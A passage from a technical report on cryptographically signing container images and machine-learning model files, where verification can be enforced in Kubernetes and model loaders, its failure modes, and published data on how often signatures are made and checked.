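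Sentry would also change how the company signs. Its tree produces different digests from those in an OMS manifest, so the training team would have to sign with Sentry too. Sentry hashes the weights but not the tokenizer or chat template, which would need a separate check. When it signs a model, it copies the private key into the graphics processor's memory, whereas a key service never releases the key.

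*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, describes a design for verifying models of 100 GB or more. If a model is too large for one GPU, the software loads and hashes one piece at a time, freeing the memory after each, and then builds a Merkle tree from the results. Several GPUs can also share the hashing. When a new version changes only some parts of a model, the software reuses the digests of the unchanged parts. The design also allows for future Intel hardware that would let a server prove to others that the check ran on an untampered system.

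The paper's estimates are harder to use than Sentry's measurements. It says that verifying 100 GB takes "several minutes" on an ordinary processor and seconds on graphics processors. But it also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or about a minute for 100 GB. It also sets a goal of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. By the paper's own figure, data moves from main memory to the graphics processor at 32 GB per second, so transferring a gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds. The goal is therefore realistic only for weights already in the graphics processor's memory.

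The OMS library includes neither design and hashes on CPUs. But version 1.1 added BLAKE3, a hash function that builds a similar tree, so many CPU cores can work on a single file.

### Signed commits and container-style packages

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, and publishers can sign their commits, the recorded changes to the repository. Each commit contains a hash of the model's whole folder at that moment. The large weight files are stored elsewhere, but the folder has a small pointer to each one that includes its SHA-256 digest, so a signed commit also covers the weights.

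But the signature is part of the repository's history. If the company downloads the files and copies them into its own bucket, the history isn't copied, so its servers have no signature to verify. The signer is whoever made the latest change, and that person may only have corrected a typo in the model's description. An OMS signer, by contrast, explicitly signs the whole list of files.

IBM signs its Granite models with OMS and tells users who download them through Git to fetch the large files before verifying. Otherwise the folder contains only pointers to those files, and the pointers' digests don't match the signed ones.

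A company can instead package a model like a container image. ModelPack, a specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), defines how. The model then has an OCI manifest and a digest, so Cosign or Notation can sign it as they sign the ranker. CNCF (2025) notes that the specification covers only part of a model's metadata and treats the model's files as opaque data. Kubernetes can attach such a package to a running container as a read-only folder.

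This benefits a company that already signs its images, because the model can use the same registry, keys and verification policy. CoSAI nevertheless recommends OMS, arguing that Notation's approach doesn't scale to large models and that most machine-learning developers don't want to depend on container tools. The first reason is less convincing than the second, because Notation signs only a short manifest, and the digests in it require about as much hashing as OMS does.

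The container signature covers the package's layers, which the client checks as they arrive. Once the client has unpacked the files, a server has no simple way to check them again using that signature, but it can check them against an OMS manifest, which lists the files exactly as they are on disk. A company can have both signatures by putting "model.sig" inside the package.

| Method | What does the signer sign? | Where is the signature? | Does it survive a copy of the files to a bucket? |
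|---|---|---|---|
| OMS | A list of all files with their digests | In a file beside the model | Yes |
| Signed commit | A commit, which includes a hash of the folder | In the Git history | Only if the whole repository is copied |
| ModelPack with Cosign or Notation | The digest of the package's manifest | In the container registry | Only if the manifest and signature go along |

### Who signs models today

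The clearest case is NVIDIA, which signs every model it publishes in NGC, its public catalogue. NGC also contains models from other publishers. CoSAI dates the start of NVIDIA's signing to March 2025, and Sigstore dates it to July. The earlier date is plausible because, according to the library's release notes, signatures from before version 1.0 were already in production use.

IBM's Granite models are also signed. The evidence for Kaggle, Google's public hub for models and datasets, covers only plans. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the announcement of version 1.0, describes how Kaggle and Hugging Face could verify signatures on upload or sign models that arrive without one. HiddenLayer reported later in 2025 that Google was still prototyping. These are all public catalogues, whose owners want strangers to trust their models. They show that signing works at scale, but not how many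 companies sign their internal models.

Companies can buy support for signing models internally. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for Trusted Artifact Signer, its commercial version of Sigstore, announce a procedure for signing and verifying models and a component that checks them on Kubernetes.

Registries offer less help with signing. The documentation for MLflow, a widely used open-source experiment tracker with a model registry, often mentions a "model signature", but this is a description of the format of the model's inputs and outputs, for example that it takes a column of text and returns a number. MLflow can infer it from sample data. It isn't cryptographic, so a tampered model with the same input and output format would have the same "signature". An auditor who asks whether a company's models have signatures could easily be told yes even if none of them are cryptographically signed.

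The large cloud providers' model registries record each version and where its files are. Amazon's SageMaker registry also lets a team mark a version as approved. That approval is an entry in the registry's own database, so a server that relies on it has to trust the registry and its administrators. CoSAI does not name any cloud provider's registry that produces OMS signatures. It advises companies that depend heavily on AWS to consider AWS Signer, which it describes as convenient but tied to Amazon's services.

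A team that uses MLflow or a file bucket can still add OMS itself. The training job signs the folder and uploads "model.sig" with the other files, and each server runs the verification command before it loads the model. The registry stores the signature like any other file and never checks it, so a server is protected only if its start-up script runs that command.

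## What must be checked before a signature counts, and where can the check be made?

A valid signature shows only that the holder of some private key signed some content. The company must still decide whose signatures it accepts for which artifact, and some program must apply that decision before the artifact runs. The main evidence on how this works is the documentation for the checking tools, which treat public and internal registries alike. Datadog, a monitoring company, has also described the checks in its internal systems.

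### Six checks, in order

Suppose a machine is about to start "ranker:prod" and has fetched the signature stored beside it. The verifier should confirm that:

1. the signature is mathematically valid for the signed payload and the signer's public key;
2. the digest in the payload is the digest of the image that will run;
3. the signer's certificate leads back to a trust root;
4. the verification policy approves this signer for this artifact;
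5. the signer made the signature while the certificate was valid;
6. the version is still current, meaning that nobody has withdrawn or replaced it.

The mathematical test uses only the payload, the signature and the key, so it can't detect a genuine signature attached to the wrong image. The verifier detects that by comparing the digest in the payload with the image's digest.

An ordinary key has no certificate. The public key is itself the trust root, so the verifier has no certificate chain or validity period to check. The only limit on the key is the list of images for which the policy accepts it.

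The words "for this artifact" matter because one signer often signs many images. If the same pipeline signs the ranker and a debugging tool, an intruder could point "ranker:prod" at the debugging tool, which has a valid signature from an approved signer. A verifier can prevent this by comparing the image name in the signed payload with the name in the request. CRI-O, a container runtime (the program that downloads and starts containers on each machine), does this, according to Kubernetes' *Verifying Container Image Signatures Within CRI Runtimes* (2023).

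Comparing names can also reject good images. The Kubernetes project once signed its images under the address of a mirror in Asia, but users downloaded them from a different address, so the names didn't match. A company that copies outside images into its internal registry also gives them new names, so its policy has to allow for that.

### One policy and three copies of the ranker

Suppose the company uses Sigstore's public services and writes this policy:

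```
images:            registry.example/ranker
trust root:        Sigstore's public certificate authority
accepted issuer:   the build system's login service
accepted signer:   the ranker's release pipeline, main branch
otherwise:         refuse
```

An intruder with a stolen push credential uploads a build and moves the "prod" tag to it. The registry has no signature for the build's digest, so the verifier rejects the image.

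Next, an engineer builds the ranker on a laptop and signs it with Cosign after logging in with a personal Google account. The signature is valid and covers the right digest, the certificate comes from Fulcio, and the engineer signed while it was valid, a ten-minute window. Only the name in the certificate is wrong. A verifier that only requires a valid signature doesn't check the name, so it accepts the build. It would accept a stranger's build too, because anyone with a Google account can get a certificate from the public service. A private Fulcio would limit certificates to people who can log in at the company, but that includes the engineer.

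Monday's build passes because its certificate names the release pipeline. The table also includes the March build discussed earlier, which has a security flaw but a genuine signature from the same pipeline.

| What "ranker:prod" points to | Rule: any valid signature | Rule: the release pipeline's signature | The pipeline's signature and a current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsigned build | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
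| A build with an employee's personal signature | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Monday's build, with the pipeline's signature | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The flawed March build, with the pipeline's signature | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

A small Kubernetes demonstration shows the difference between the first two rules. CRI-O downloaded a signed test image when the policy named the right signer's email address. When the policy named a different address, CRI-O refused the same image and reported whose signature it had found. It also refused an unsigned image.

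In a keyless policy, an identity consists of an issuer, the login service that authenticated the signer, and a subject, the signer's name on that service. A policy needs both because a different login service might let users choose the same name. *ImageValidatingPolicy*, Kyverno's documentation of its current policy type, gives an example in which the subject specifies a repository, a workflow file and a branch.

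Loose patterns can undo this. The same page's example of pattern matching fits any workflow in any GitHub repository, so on its own it would approve a stranger's pipeline. Some samples in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* specify a certificate authority but no identities. A sample policy from Ratify, a verifier often used with Notation signatures, sets its trusted identities to "*", which covers every signer with a certificate from the trusted authority. These samples illustrate other features, but a team that copied one unchanged would get something close to the first rule in the table.

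In Sigstore's controller, an image must satisfy every policy that matches it, but within one policy any one of the listed signers is enough. If the company wants signatures from both the release pipeline and the testing team, it needs two policies, because a single policy that lists both would accept an image that only the testers had signed.

Users seem to find policy configuration and verification hard. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 3,900 GitHub issues from five families of signing tools between 2021 and 2025, and found that both were among the areas with the most reported problems. The issues come from the tools' public repositories, so they show where users get stuck but not how many internal policies are wrong.

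### Old versions with good signatures

The March build passes the first five checks and always will, because finding a flaw in a program doesn't change its signature.

Checking that a signature was made within the certificate's validity period rules out signatures made after the certificate expired, but not old versions that were signed on time. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, define an acceptance test with four parts: a valid signature, an authorised signer, proof of an entry in a transparency log, and freshness, meaning that the log entry dates from within the certificate's validity period. They write that this prevents the replay of stale signatures. But if the March build's certificate was valid from 10:00 to 10:10 on 3 March and its log entry is from 10:03, the build still meets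 the freshness condition in December.

Revocation doesn't solve the problem either, because it withdraws trust in the signer rather than in a single build. Ratify can check certificate revocation lists for Notation signatures, which helps if somebody steals the ranker team's key. But revoking the certificate over one bad build could also cause the team's good builds to be rejected. Keyless certificates expire too soon for revocation to matter, and removing the pipeline from the policy would reject every build it ever signed.

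The company can reject one version by adding that version's digest to a list of forbidden images, which Fotiou and colleagues advise doing after an attack. The list has to contain every affected build. If the flaw was in all the releases from January to March, somebody must find and list them all, including copies built for other processor types.

The reverse approach is to list the digests that may run now. For a single service, pinning the digest in the deployment file has the same effect and excludes all old builds at once.

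A third method is to require recent evidence. A sample policy from Sigstore accepts an image only if it has a signed vulnerability scan that started and finished between two dates. The company could rescan only the current release each week and refuse any image whose last scan is more than 14 days old. This rule would block the March build by mid-April at the latest, but it would also block the current ranker if the scanning job broke for two weeks. The dates in the sample are also fixed, so a job would have to update them.

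CNCF's *Runtime supply chain verification using the Node Resource Interface (NRI)* (2026) describes a plugin that can refuse an image when a signed statement lists it as affected by a known flaw. The security team could withdraw the March build by publishing such a statement. But the plugin fetches statements from the registry, so anyone who controls the registry could withhold the new one. The image would then pass if the policy allows missing statements, and even if the policy requires one, an old statement that the image is unaffected might still satisfy it.

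The plugin also has a shortcut for large clusters. It skips its own checks if a trusted service has signed a summary stating that the image passed the service's checks. A summary from March would therefore let the build run despite a later warning, so the company would have to withdraw the summary as well.

Caches delay withdrawal further. According to Kyverno's *Verify Images*, which documents the older policy type, Kyverno caches a successful check for 60 minutes by default. If an administrator deletes a signature from the registry, the image can pass for up to another hour. Changing the policy ends the cached approval immediately, so it is the faster way to block an image.

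Very new signatures carry a different risk, because a thief who can sign in the pipeline's name passes every check until somebody notices. Fotiou and colleagues suggest a waiting period. If the company inspects the log every hour and refuses signatures less than two hours old, it has at least an hour to react to a signature its pipeline didn't make. Urgent security fixes also have to wait two hours.

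### Fixing the tag to a digest

The verifier needs a digest to check, but the deployment file may contain only a tag, such as "ranker:prod". Suppose a controller looks up the tag at 14:00:00, finds sha256:3fa1… and approves its signature. Somebody moves the tag at 14:00:10. At 14:00:20 a machine looks up the tag again and downloads sha256:b07c…, which nobody has checked.

The gap can last much longer than 20 seconds. If the deployment file sets machines to always pull the image, the runtime looks up the tag every time it launches a container, according to Kubernetes. A container that crashes three months later can restart with whatever "prod" points to by then, without passing through the controller again.

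The controller can fix this by replacing the tag with the digest it checked, so that the machine is told to run ranker@sha256:3fa1…. Sigstore's controller does this, as does Kyverno's older policy type by default. Kyverno's newer policy type has a setting for it.

Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns that the services that modify requests run in no fixed order, so one of them could overwrite the digest after it is inserted. It recommends a second check on the final version of the request. Kyverno's older policy type first verifies the image and inserts the digest. Once all changes are complete, it confirms that the request contains a digest and a mark showing that the image passed.

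### Checking at promotion between registries

Many companies keep new builds in one registry and copy approved ones to another, from which production machines download. The copy job can verify the ranker's signature first and leave the image out of the second registry if the check fails. Checking at this point gives the earliest warning, and no production service has to wait for it.

A job that copies an image must also copy its signature if anything downstream will check it again. In Cosign's older format, the signature has its own tag, so a job that copies only the "prod" tag leaves the signature behind. Red Hat documents a separate command for mirroring such signatures. Chen (2024) explains in *Secure your container images with signature verification* that Datadog's registry copies images and signatures to remote data centres asynchronously. With this design, an image could arrive shortly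 before its signature, and a strict verifier would have to refuse it and try again.

Anyone who can push directly to the production registry can bypass the promotion check, and so can an administrator who changes a tag there after the copy. The check therefore protects running services only if the copy job's account is secure and no other account can write to that registry.

### Checking at admission to the cluster

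An admission controller can check signatures before a Kubernetes cluster runs an image. When somebody tries to run the ranker, the cluster's API server, which receives all such requests, passes the request to the controller. The controller looks up the image's digest, fetches the signature from the registry, applies the policy, and allows or rejects the request. One installation covers the whole cluster, and if the image is rejected, the person deploying it gets an error message straight away.

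Docker recommends Kyverno for Cosign signatures and Ratify with Gatekeeper for Notation signatures, although Kyverno can verify both. Kyverno needs permission to read signatures from an internal registry. Its newer policy type doesn't use the login details in the deployment file, so an administrator has to supply them separately. Administrators can also grant exceptions that let particular workloads skip a policy.

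Ratify verifies the signature, and Gatekeeper, a general policy tool, uses the result to admit or refuse the image. Ratify's *Gatekeeper Policy Authoring* warns that at any verification level other than "strict", Ratify may report success even though an underlying check failed. A Gatekeeper rule based only on the overall result would then admit the image.

Sigstore's policy-controller checks images only in namespaces (sections of a cluster) that an administrator has labelled. There, it refuses any image that no policy covers. If the ranker runs in an unlabelled namespace, its image is not checked and no error appears. An administrator can instead have the controller check every namespace that isn't exempt, but Sigstore cautions that this may cause problems for the cluster's own components.

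According to the same page, the controller supports the newer bundle format only for attestations, not for plain signatures. Cosign 3 uses bundles by default, so a company should test Cosign 3 with the controller before relying on them.

An admission controller can't check a container that never passes through the API server. Kubernetes lists several ways for that to happen:

- Each machine can start "static" containers from files in a local folder. If such a container fails the admission check, it still runs, and the API server merely doesn't list it.
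- The kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each machine, has its own network interface. Somebody with access to it can run commands inside existing containers without an admission check or an audit record.
- Somebody who can write directly to etcd, the cluster's database, can create new workloads there.
- Somebody with access to the container runtime's local socket can start a container on that machine.

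All of these require more access than a stolen push credential gives, so they matter mainly when the attacker is an insider or is already inside the cluster.

Datadog decided against admission checks because the API server would have had to wait for the controller, and the controller for the registry. Chen writes that only individual machines had depended on the registry until then, and Datadog didn't want a slow registry to hold up the whole cluster.

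### Checking on each machine

The container runtime can verify the signature itself when it downloads the image. This covers static containers and anything else an admission controller misses. Datadog added this check to containerd, the runtime it uses. If the check fails, containerd reports a download error and the kubelet tries again later, so a brief fault causes a delay. Chen reports little or no increase in download time. The method requires control over the machines, which customers of managed Kubernetes services may not have.

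containerd's *Image Verification* describes the mechanism. An administrator puts one or more checking programs in a folder. Before each download, containerd gives every program the image's name and digest, and it continues only if all of them approve. If the folder is empty or missing, containerd downloads everything without a warning. A spelling mistake in the folder's path would therefore switch the check off. The sample configuration runs at most ten programs, in which case containerd skips any beyond the tenth in alphabetical order.

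CRI-O reads its rules from a policy file on each machine. Keeping hundreds of these files consistent by hand would be difficult, so OKD, a Kubernetes distribution, lets an administrator write one policy and copies it to every machine.

The main weakness of checking signatures at download is that it misses images already on the machine. Suppose a team runs an unsigned build of the ranker in a namespace with no signature rules, and the machine keeps a copy. If someone then runs the same image on that machine in a namespace that requires signatures, the image isn't downloaded again, so it isn't checked. The Kubernetes project concluded in 2023 that CRI-O would have to check again when it creates the container.

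Some systems still check signatures only at download. Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes machines, doesn't recheck stored images, according to Sidero Labs' *Verifying Image Signatures*. It also allows any image that no rule covers, unless the administrator ends the list of rules with one that denies everything else.

The CNCF plugin closes this gap by checking the image whenever the runtime creates a container, including from a stored image. It works with both containerd and CRI-O. It looks for signed statements about how the image was built and whether known flaws affect it, so a company that has only plain signatures would need to start producing those statements. The plugin is off until an administrator configures it, and it can't yet run in networks without a connection to a registry.

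No check that runs on a machine can stop someone with full administrator rights on that machine, because they can shut down the checking program, replace its policy file or change the runtime's settings.

### Checking in the program that loads the model

The company serves its 140 GB language model from a container whose image is much smaller than the model. The image contains the serving software and a start-up script, which downloads the model from a file bucket. A typical start might look like this:

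| Time | Event | What an image signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The admission controller approves the server's image | The image |
| 14:00:05 | The runtime verifies the image and creates the container | The image |
| 14:00:10 | The script begins to download the model | Only the script |
| 14:03:00 | The server loads the weights | Only the server program |

If somebody has replaced the model in the bucket, both image checks still pass, because the image hasn't changed. The admission controller finishes before the download begins, and the runtime doesn't inspect what a container fetches later. The script or the server program therefore has to check the model, using OMS or a similar format. The model needs the same six checks as an image, with the signed list of files in place of the image's manifest.

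The signed image should contain the script, the name of the approved training pipeline and the trust root. An attacker who wants to weaken the model check then has to produce a new image, which the image checks will reject. If the deployment file supplies these settings instead, anyone who can edit that file can name a different signer or turn the check off without invalidating the image's signature.

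An old model is as much of a problem as an old image, since last year's weights still have a valid signature. The company can put the current model's root digest in the deployment file and have the script compare it with the signed digest. Someone must then update the deployment file at each release, but the server will refuse every earlier model.

A check in the start-up script protects only that server. A researcher's notebook or a batch job that reads the same bucket needs its own check. Some servers load models while they run, for example to switch to a new version or add an adapter (a small set of extra weights for a particular task). The server program has to verify these models itself because the script has already finished. To keep the files from changing between the check and the load, the script can copy them to a folder that no other program can write to, then verify and load that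 copy.

If the company packages the model like a container image and has Kubernetes attach it as a folder, the cluster receives a reference to the model before the container starts. An image policy could then cover the model too, but the company should test this with an unsigned model. Kyverno's sample policies check the images of a workload's containers, which don't include an attached model.

### Audit mode and enforcement

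In audit mode, a verifier makes all its checks and records any failures, but still lets the artifact run. In enforcement mode, it blocks any artifact that fails. In Kyverno, these settings are named "Audit" and "Deny". Sigstore's controller enforces by default but has a "warn" mode. Microsoft explains that with self-installed Ratify, an Azure policy in audit mode marks a workload as non-compliant without stopping it.

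Audit mode is a useful first stage because it shows which images enforcement would block, but it doesn't stop an attack. If the intruder's unsigned ranker starts at 14:00 and somebody reads the log at 17:00, the ranker has had three hours to copy data.

Some products offer only auditing. Microsoft's *Image Integrity* describes a managed version of Ratify and Gatekeeper for Azure's Kubernetes service. It lists audit as the only available effect, and Microsoft tells customers not to use the feature in production. A customer who wants to refuse unsigned images has to install Ratify separately.

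### When the verifier can't be reached

If a verifier crashes or loses its connection to the registry, a system that lets artifacts run unchecked fails open, and one that refuses them fails closed. This setting is separate from audit mode. One of Kyverno's sample policies combines auditing with failing closed, so the cluster runs an unsigned image while Kyverno is working but refuses even a properly signed one when Kyverno is down.

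| Setting | Unsigned image, verifier working | Any image, verifier down |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce, fail closed | Refused | Refused |
| Enforce, fail open | Refused | Runs |
| Audit, fail closed | Runs and leaves a record | Refused |
| Audit, fail open | Runs and leaves a record | Runs |

According to Kubernetes, its default is to reject a request if an admission controller doesn't answer. Gatekeeper 3.17 overrides that default and fails open, according to OPA Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, which means it lets the request through and relies on a later audit to find violations. A company that installs Ratify with that version of Gatekeeper and keeps its default setting therefore has no signature enforcement while Gatekeeper is down.

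Gatekeeper fails open by default because failing closed can lock up a cluster. The controller usually runs on the machines it protects, so if an administrator deletes every machine, the controller stops too. Adding a new machine then requires the controller's approval, but the controller can't start until there is a machine to run it. An administrator can break the deadlock by deleting the controller's registration, because Kubernetes doesn't send that request to the controller for approval. Exempting system components from the check reduces the risk, but OPA Gatekeeper warns that it is hard to identify everything a cluster needs in order to recover.

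The link between the verifier and the registry can fail separately. If the registry is down altogether, a machine without a copy of the ranker can't start it whether the verifier fails open or closed, but the setting matters for machines that already have the image. By default, the CNCF plugin fails open when it can't reach the registry, so it logs a warning and lets the container start. It also caches earlier results, for 24 hours in the sample configuration, so a ranker that passed in the morning can restart during an afternoon outage even if the company has chosen to fail closed.

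After repeated failures, the plugin stops contacting the registry for a while. If it is set to fail open, images it has never checked can run during that pause. An attacker who has already placed a malicious image on the machine could interrupt the plugin's connection to the registry and start the image during the pause. If the plugin is set to fail closed, the same interruption would only keep new containers from starting.

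## How often are images and models signed, and how often are the signatures verified?

A company can sign every image and still check hardly any of them, so signing and checking need separate measurements. There are four rates to consider:

```
signing rate      = signed artifacts ÷ all artifacts
validity rate     = valid signatures ÷ all signatures
verification rate = checked starts ÷ all starts
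enforcement rate  = starts that a failed check would stop ÷ all starts
```

Suppose the build system correctly signs all 400 images in the company's internal registry, and the company runs four equally busy clusters. One cluster refuses images that fail verification, another only logs the failures, and two don't check at all, so an unsigned image would run in three of the four. The signing and validity rates are 100%, the verification rate is 50% and the enforcement rate is 25%.

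Most published figures are signing rates from public registries and surveys by security vendors. The best evidence on verification inside companies is a small set of interviews.

### Interviews at 13 organisations

Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 practitioners at 13 organisations, typically for about 50 minutes each. They began recruiting from the organising committee of KubeCon 2023, a conference about Kubernetes and related cloud software, because one of the researchers was a member. Six interviewees came from that committee and seven from the researchers' industry contacts, and other interviewees recommended the remaining five. All worked for companies with security products or on their own company's security team.

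All 18 said that their organisations sign their final products. Far fewer described checking signatures at any stage:

| Stage | Interviewees who reported signing | Interviewees who reported verification |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes by the organisation's own staff | 14 | 3 |
| Reviewed source code, before the build | 14 | 4 |
| Build output, before deployment | 14 | 2 |
| Components from outside | 6, after their own review | 3 |
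| Final product | 18 | Hard to determine |

The third row is closest to an internal registry, where a build system stores an image and a cluster later fetches it. The two interviewees who described verification at that stage worked for the same organisation. One of them said they sign their code and then verify that it "was built in our specific build system".

The three interviewees who verified outside components treated verification as optional, and interviewees said such checks mostly apply to commercial software. For open-source components, they relied on methods such as vulnerability scanning, rebuilding from source and keeping internal copies. Another interviewee, whose company signs its container images, knew of no customer who verified those signatures. Six of the 18 interviewees named the lack of verification as a challenge in itself, alongside others such as key management.

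The researchers didn't choose the interviewees at random, so one organisation in 13 is not an estimate for companies in general. They also relied on what people told them and didn't inspect any registry or cluster. But people from this background probably know and care more about signing than most, so a typical company is unlikely to verify signatures more than the interviewees' companies do.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study of Sigstore's usability by the same research group, reports 17 interviews, again at 13 organisations. These appear to be largely the same interviews as in the first study, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. With one person removed from the first study's list of participants, the other 17 match the second study's list row by row in role and years of experience. One interviewee's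 remark about GitHub identities also appears in both papers.

The group tried to broaden its evidence with a survey, but it got only seven usable responses after five months of requests in the Sigstore community.

### Signing rates in public registries

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures directly. They covered 2015 to 2023 and included only packages with at least five versions. Besides Docker Hub and Hugging Face, they examined Maven Central, the main registry for Java code, and PyPI, the main one for Python. The results for 2023 were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other figures:

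| Registry | What they counted | Signed | Valid, as a share of signatures | Signed and valid, as a share of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Files | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | Tags | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Files | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.015% |

Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures. More than a quarter of its signatures still failed the check, mostly because the public key had expired or the researchers couldn't find it. They counted a key as expired if it was out of date when they ran the check. In most of these cases, the publisher had signed before the key expired. But over the whole period, about one in six of the signatures with expired keys dated from after the key's expiry, so they were never valid.

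The Docker Hub figure covers only Docker Content Trust, the older system that Docker is about to shut down. A publisher who signed with Cosign would count as unsigned, so the true signing rate may have been higher. All the signatures were valid because the tool doesn't let a publisher upload a bad one.

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits had signatures, and the site marked 296 of them as verified, or about one in every 6,800 commits. Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers couldn't find out why the other signatures failed. The data ends more than a year before the first release of OMS, so it doesn't include the models that NVIDIA and IBM now sign.

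All these rates give an abandoned package the same weight as a popular one, which makes them hard to apply to an internal registry. Suppose a company's registry stores 10,000 images, of which 200 are in use, and its build system began signing recently. If 190 of the images in use are signed and none of the rest are, the signing rate is 1.9% for the whole registry but 95% for the images in use.

The 2023 figures are out of date, and newer counts are scarce. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how code registries have changed since then. PyPI stopped accepting the older type of signature in May 2023 and made Sigstore-based attestations generally available in November 2024. Since July 2025, npm has generated provenance by default for packages that a build system publishes through npm's login-based method. There appears to be no comparable recent count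 of Cosign signatures on public images or of OMS signatures on public models.

Kalu and colleagues cite 46 million signatures made with Sigstore in the first 13 months after its public release in 2021. That number shows heavy use, but it doesn't show what share of images or models are signed, because it covers many kinds of artifact and nobody knows how many unsigned ones people published in the same period.

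### Registry rules and publicised attacks

Schorlemmer and colleagues also asked what makes publishers sign. They couldn't assign publishers to registries at random, so they compared signing rates before and after particular events, allowing six months for an effect to appear. If a registry's own rule matters, the rate should change only in that registry, whereas a famous attack should raise the rate in several registries at once.

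Registry rules seemed to affect signing rates. In March 2018 PyPI removed parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. In September 2019 Docker Hub began to show more information about tags and security scans. Its signing rate rose noticeably from early 2020, while the rates at PyPI and Maven Central did not change significantly. But Docker Hub's rate was back at 1.0% in 2023. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and its rate stayed high throughout.

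Signing on Docker Hub did not rise noticeably in the months after an intrusion there in April 2019, which forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, which led to new government guidance on software security, had no discernible effect either.

The finding of "no discernible effect" depends partly on the threshold. The researchers required a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. For SolarWinds, the p-value was 0.021 at both Maven Central and Docker Hub, which would pass the more common threshold of 0.05. But using the same method, the researchers also found a significant change at Docker Hub after PyPI redesigned its website, which should have had no effect there. That change was slightly larger than either change after SolarWinds, so differences of this size are probably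 noise.

The interviews support the same conclusion, although Kalu and colleagues write in their discussion that their findings for industry show the opposite. By their own count, only one of the security failures that interviewees described, a vulnerability rather than an attack, led the organisation to change how it signs. Usually the organisation fixed the immediate problem and left its signing process unchanged.

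Comparing registries gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because Maven Central's publishers may differ from Docker Hub's in ways other than the rule they follow. The result is still relevant to an internal registry, because its operator can also set rules and has more power over the people who upload. Maven Central's 73% validity rate suggests that a signing rule also needs tools that produce valid signatures and keep the public keys available.

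The study also found that starting to sign is harder than continuing. On the three registries that don't require signing, an artifact was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier one in the same package had one. Some of this may be because some publishers care more about security than others. It also fits the way build systems work, since a job that signs one release will sign the next without further effort.

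### How many downloads from Docker Hub involve a check

Docker reported in 2026 that fewer than 0.05% of pulls from Docker Hub rely on Content Trust. This figure concerns verification, unlike the 1.0% of tags. It is close to an enforcement rate, because clients using Content Trust refuse unsigned tags.

One percentage counts pulls, and a single popular image can account for millions of them, while the other counts each tag once, so the two can't be read as a before-and-after comparison. By 2026 Docker had also told users of its Official Images to turn Content Trust off, so the share of pulls may once have been higher. That share doesn't include checks made with Cosign or Notation, or by an admission controller such as Kyverno.

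The number can't be applied directly to internal registries, but it was likely low partly because users had to turn on Content Trust themselves, and that may be true of internal checks too. A company with a similar optional check should expect few teams to use it. Unlike Docker, though, the company can turn the check on for every machine its teams use.

### What companies report in surveys

Surveys come closer to internal registries because they ask companies about their own practices. The most direct question about images is in DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security* (2026), for which a research firm surveyed 222 IT and security professionals. Asked whether they sign container images before deploying them to production, they answered:

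| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Always | 12% |
| Sometimes, for certain workloads or environments | 32% |
| Planning to start within six months | 25% |
| Never, and no immediate plans | 14% |
| Not sure | 17% |

In DigiCert's survey, 44% of respondents sign at least some images, but only about one in eight always does. The question didn't cover whether anything checks the signatures later.

DigiCert sells signing products, and a third of the respondents use its signing tools, so companies that sign may be overrepresented in the sample. But DigiCert also benefits from reporting that many companies have yet to start. Respondents who plan to start signing may not all follow through. A quarter of respondents said they would start signing images within six months, but only 20% listed container signing among their top priorities for the next 12 to 18 months.

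The survey also suggests that the interviewees were unusual. Only 14% of DigiCert's respondents said they use open-source signing tools such as Cosign, whereas 13 of the 17 people interviewed for the Sigstore study said their organisations use Sigstore.

Other surveys give figures from 16% to 63%. Cloud Native Now's *Survey Surfaces Raft of Container Security Challenges* reports the 16% figure, from a survey by BellSoft, a software company that mainly works on an open version of Java. BellSoft surveyed 427 developers, according to Smith's *Strategies for Container-Related Incidents Impact Security Goals* (2026). Red Hat's *The state of cloud-native security* (2026) surveyed 600 IT professionals at companies with at least 100 employees. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) includes a survey of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals in eight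 countries. All three companies sell software or services to the kind of organisation they surveyed.

| Survey | Practice | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BellSoft, in Cloud Native Now | Using image signing | 16% | Signing |
| DigiCert | Signing images always or sometimes | 44% | Signing |
| Red Hat | Using "container image signing & verification" | 49% | Signing and verification together |
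| JFrog | Signing build data and metadata | 63% | Signing, but of records about a build |
| JFrog | Validating package signatures before publishing | 63% | Verification, but before release |

Differences in how the surveys worded their questions explain some of the spread. A company that signs images for one project could answer yes to Red Hat's question but not "always" to DigiCert's. Red Hat's 49% is close to DigiCert's 44% for any signing. BellSoft's figure may be lower because BellSoft surveyed developers, who don't always know what a separate platform team does to their images after the build.

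Red Hat's figure combines two practices in one answer, so it isn't a verification rate and can't be used to work out how many companies only sign. It also doesn't measure how many of a company's images or clusters are covered, or whether a failed check stops anything.

JFrog's 63% for validation and the one organisation in 13 from the interviews refer to checks at different points. A publisher who validates a package before release can catch a fault in the build process, but only a later check can detect that somebody has since replaced the package in the registry.

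More of JFrog's respondents said their organisation signs build metadata (63%) than said it logs such metadata (54%). An organisation has to produce metadata before it can sign it, so some respondents may have understood the questions loosely.
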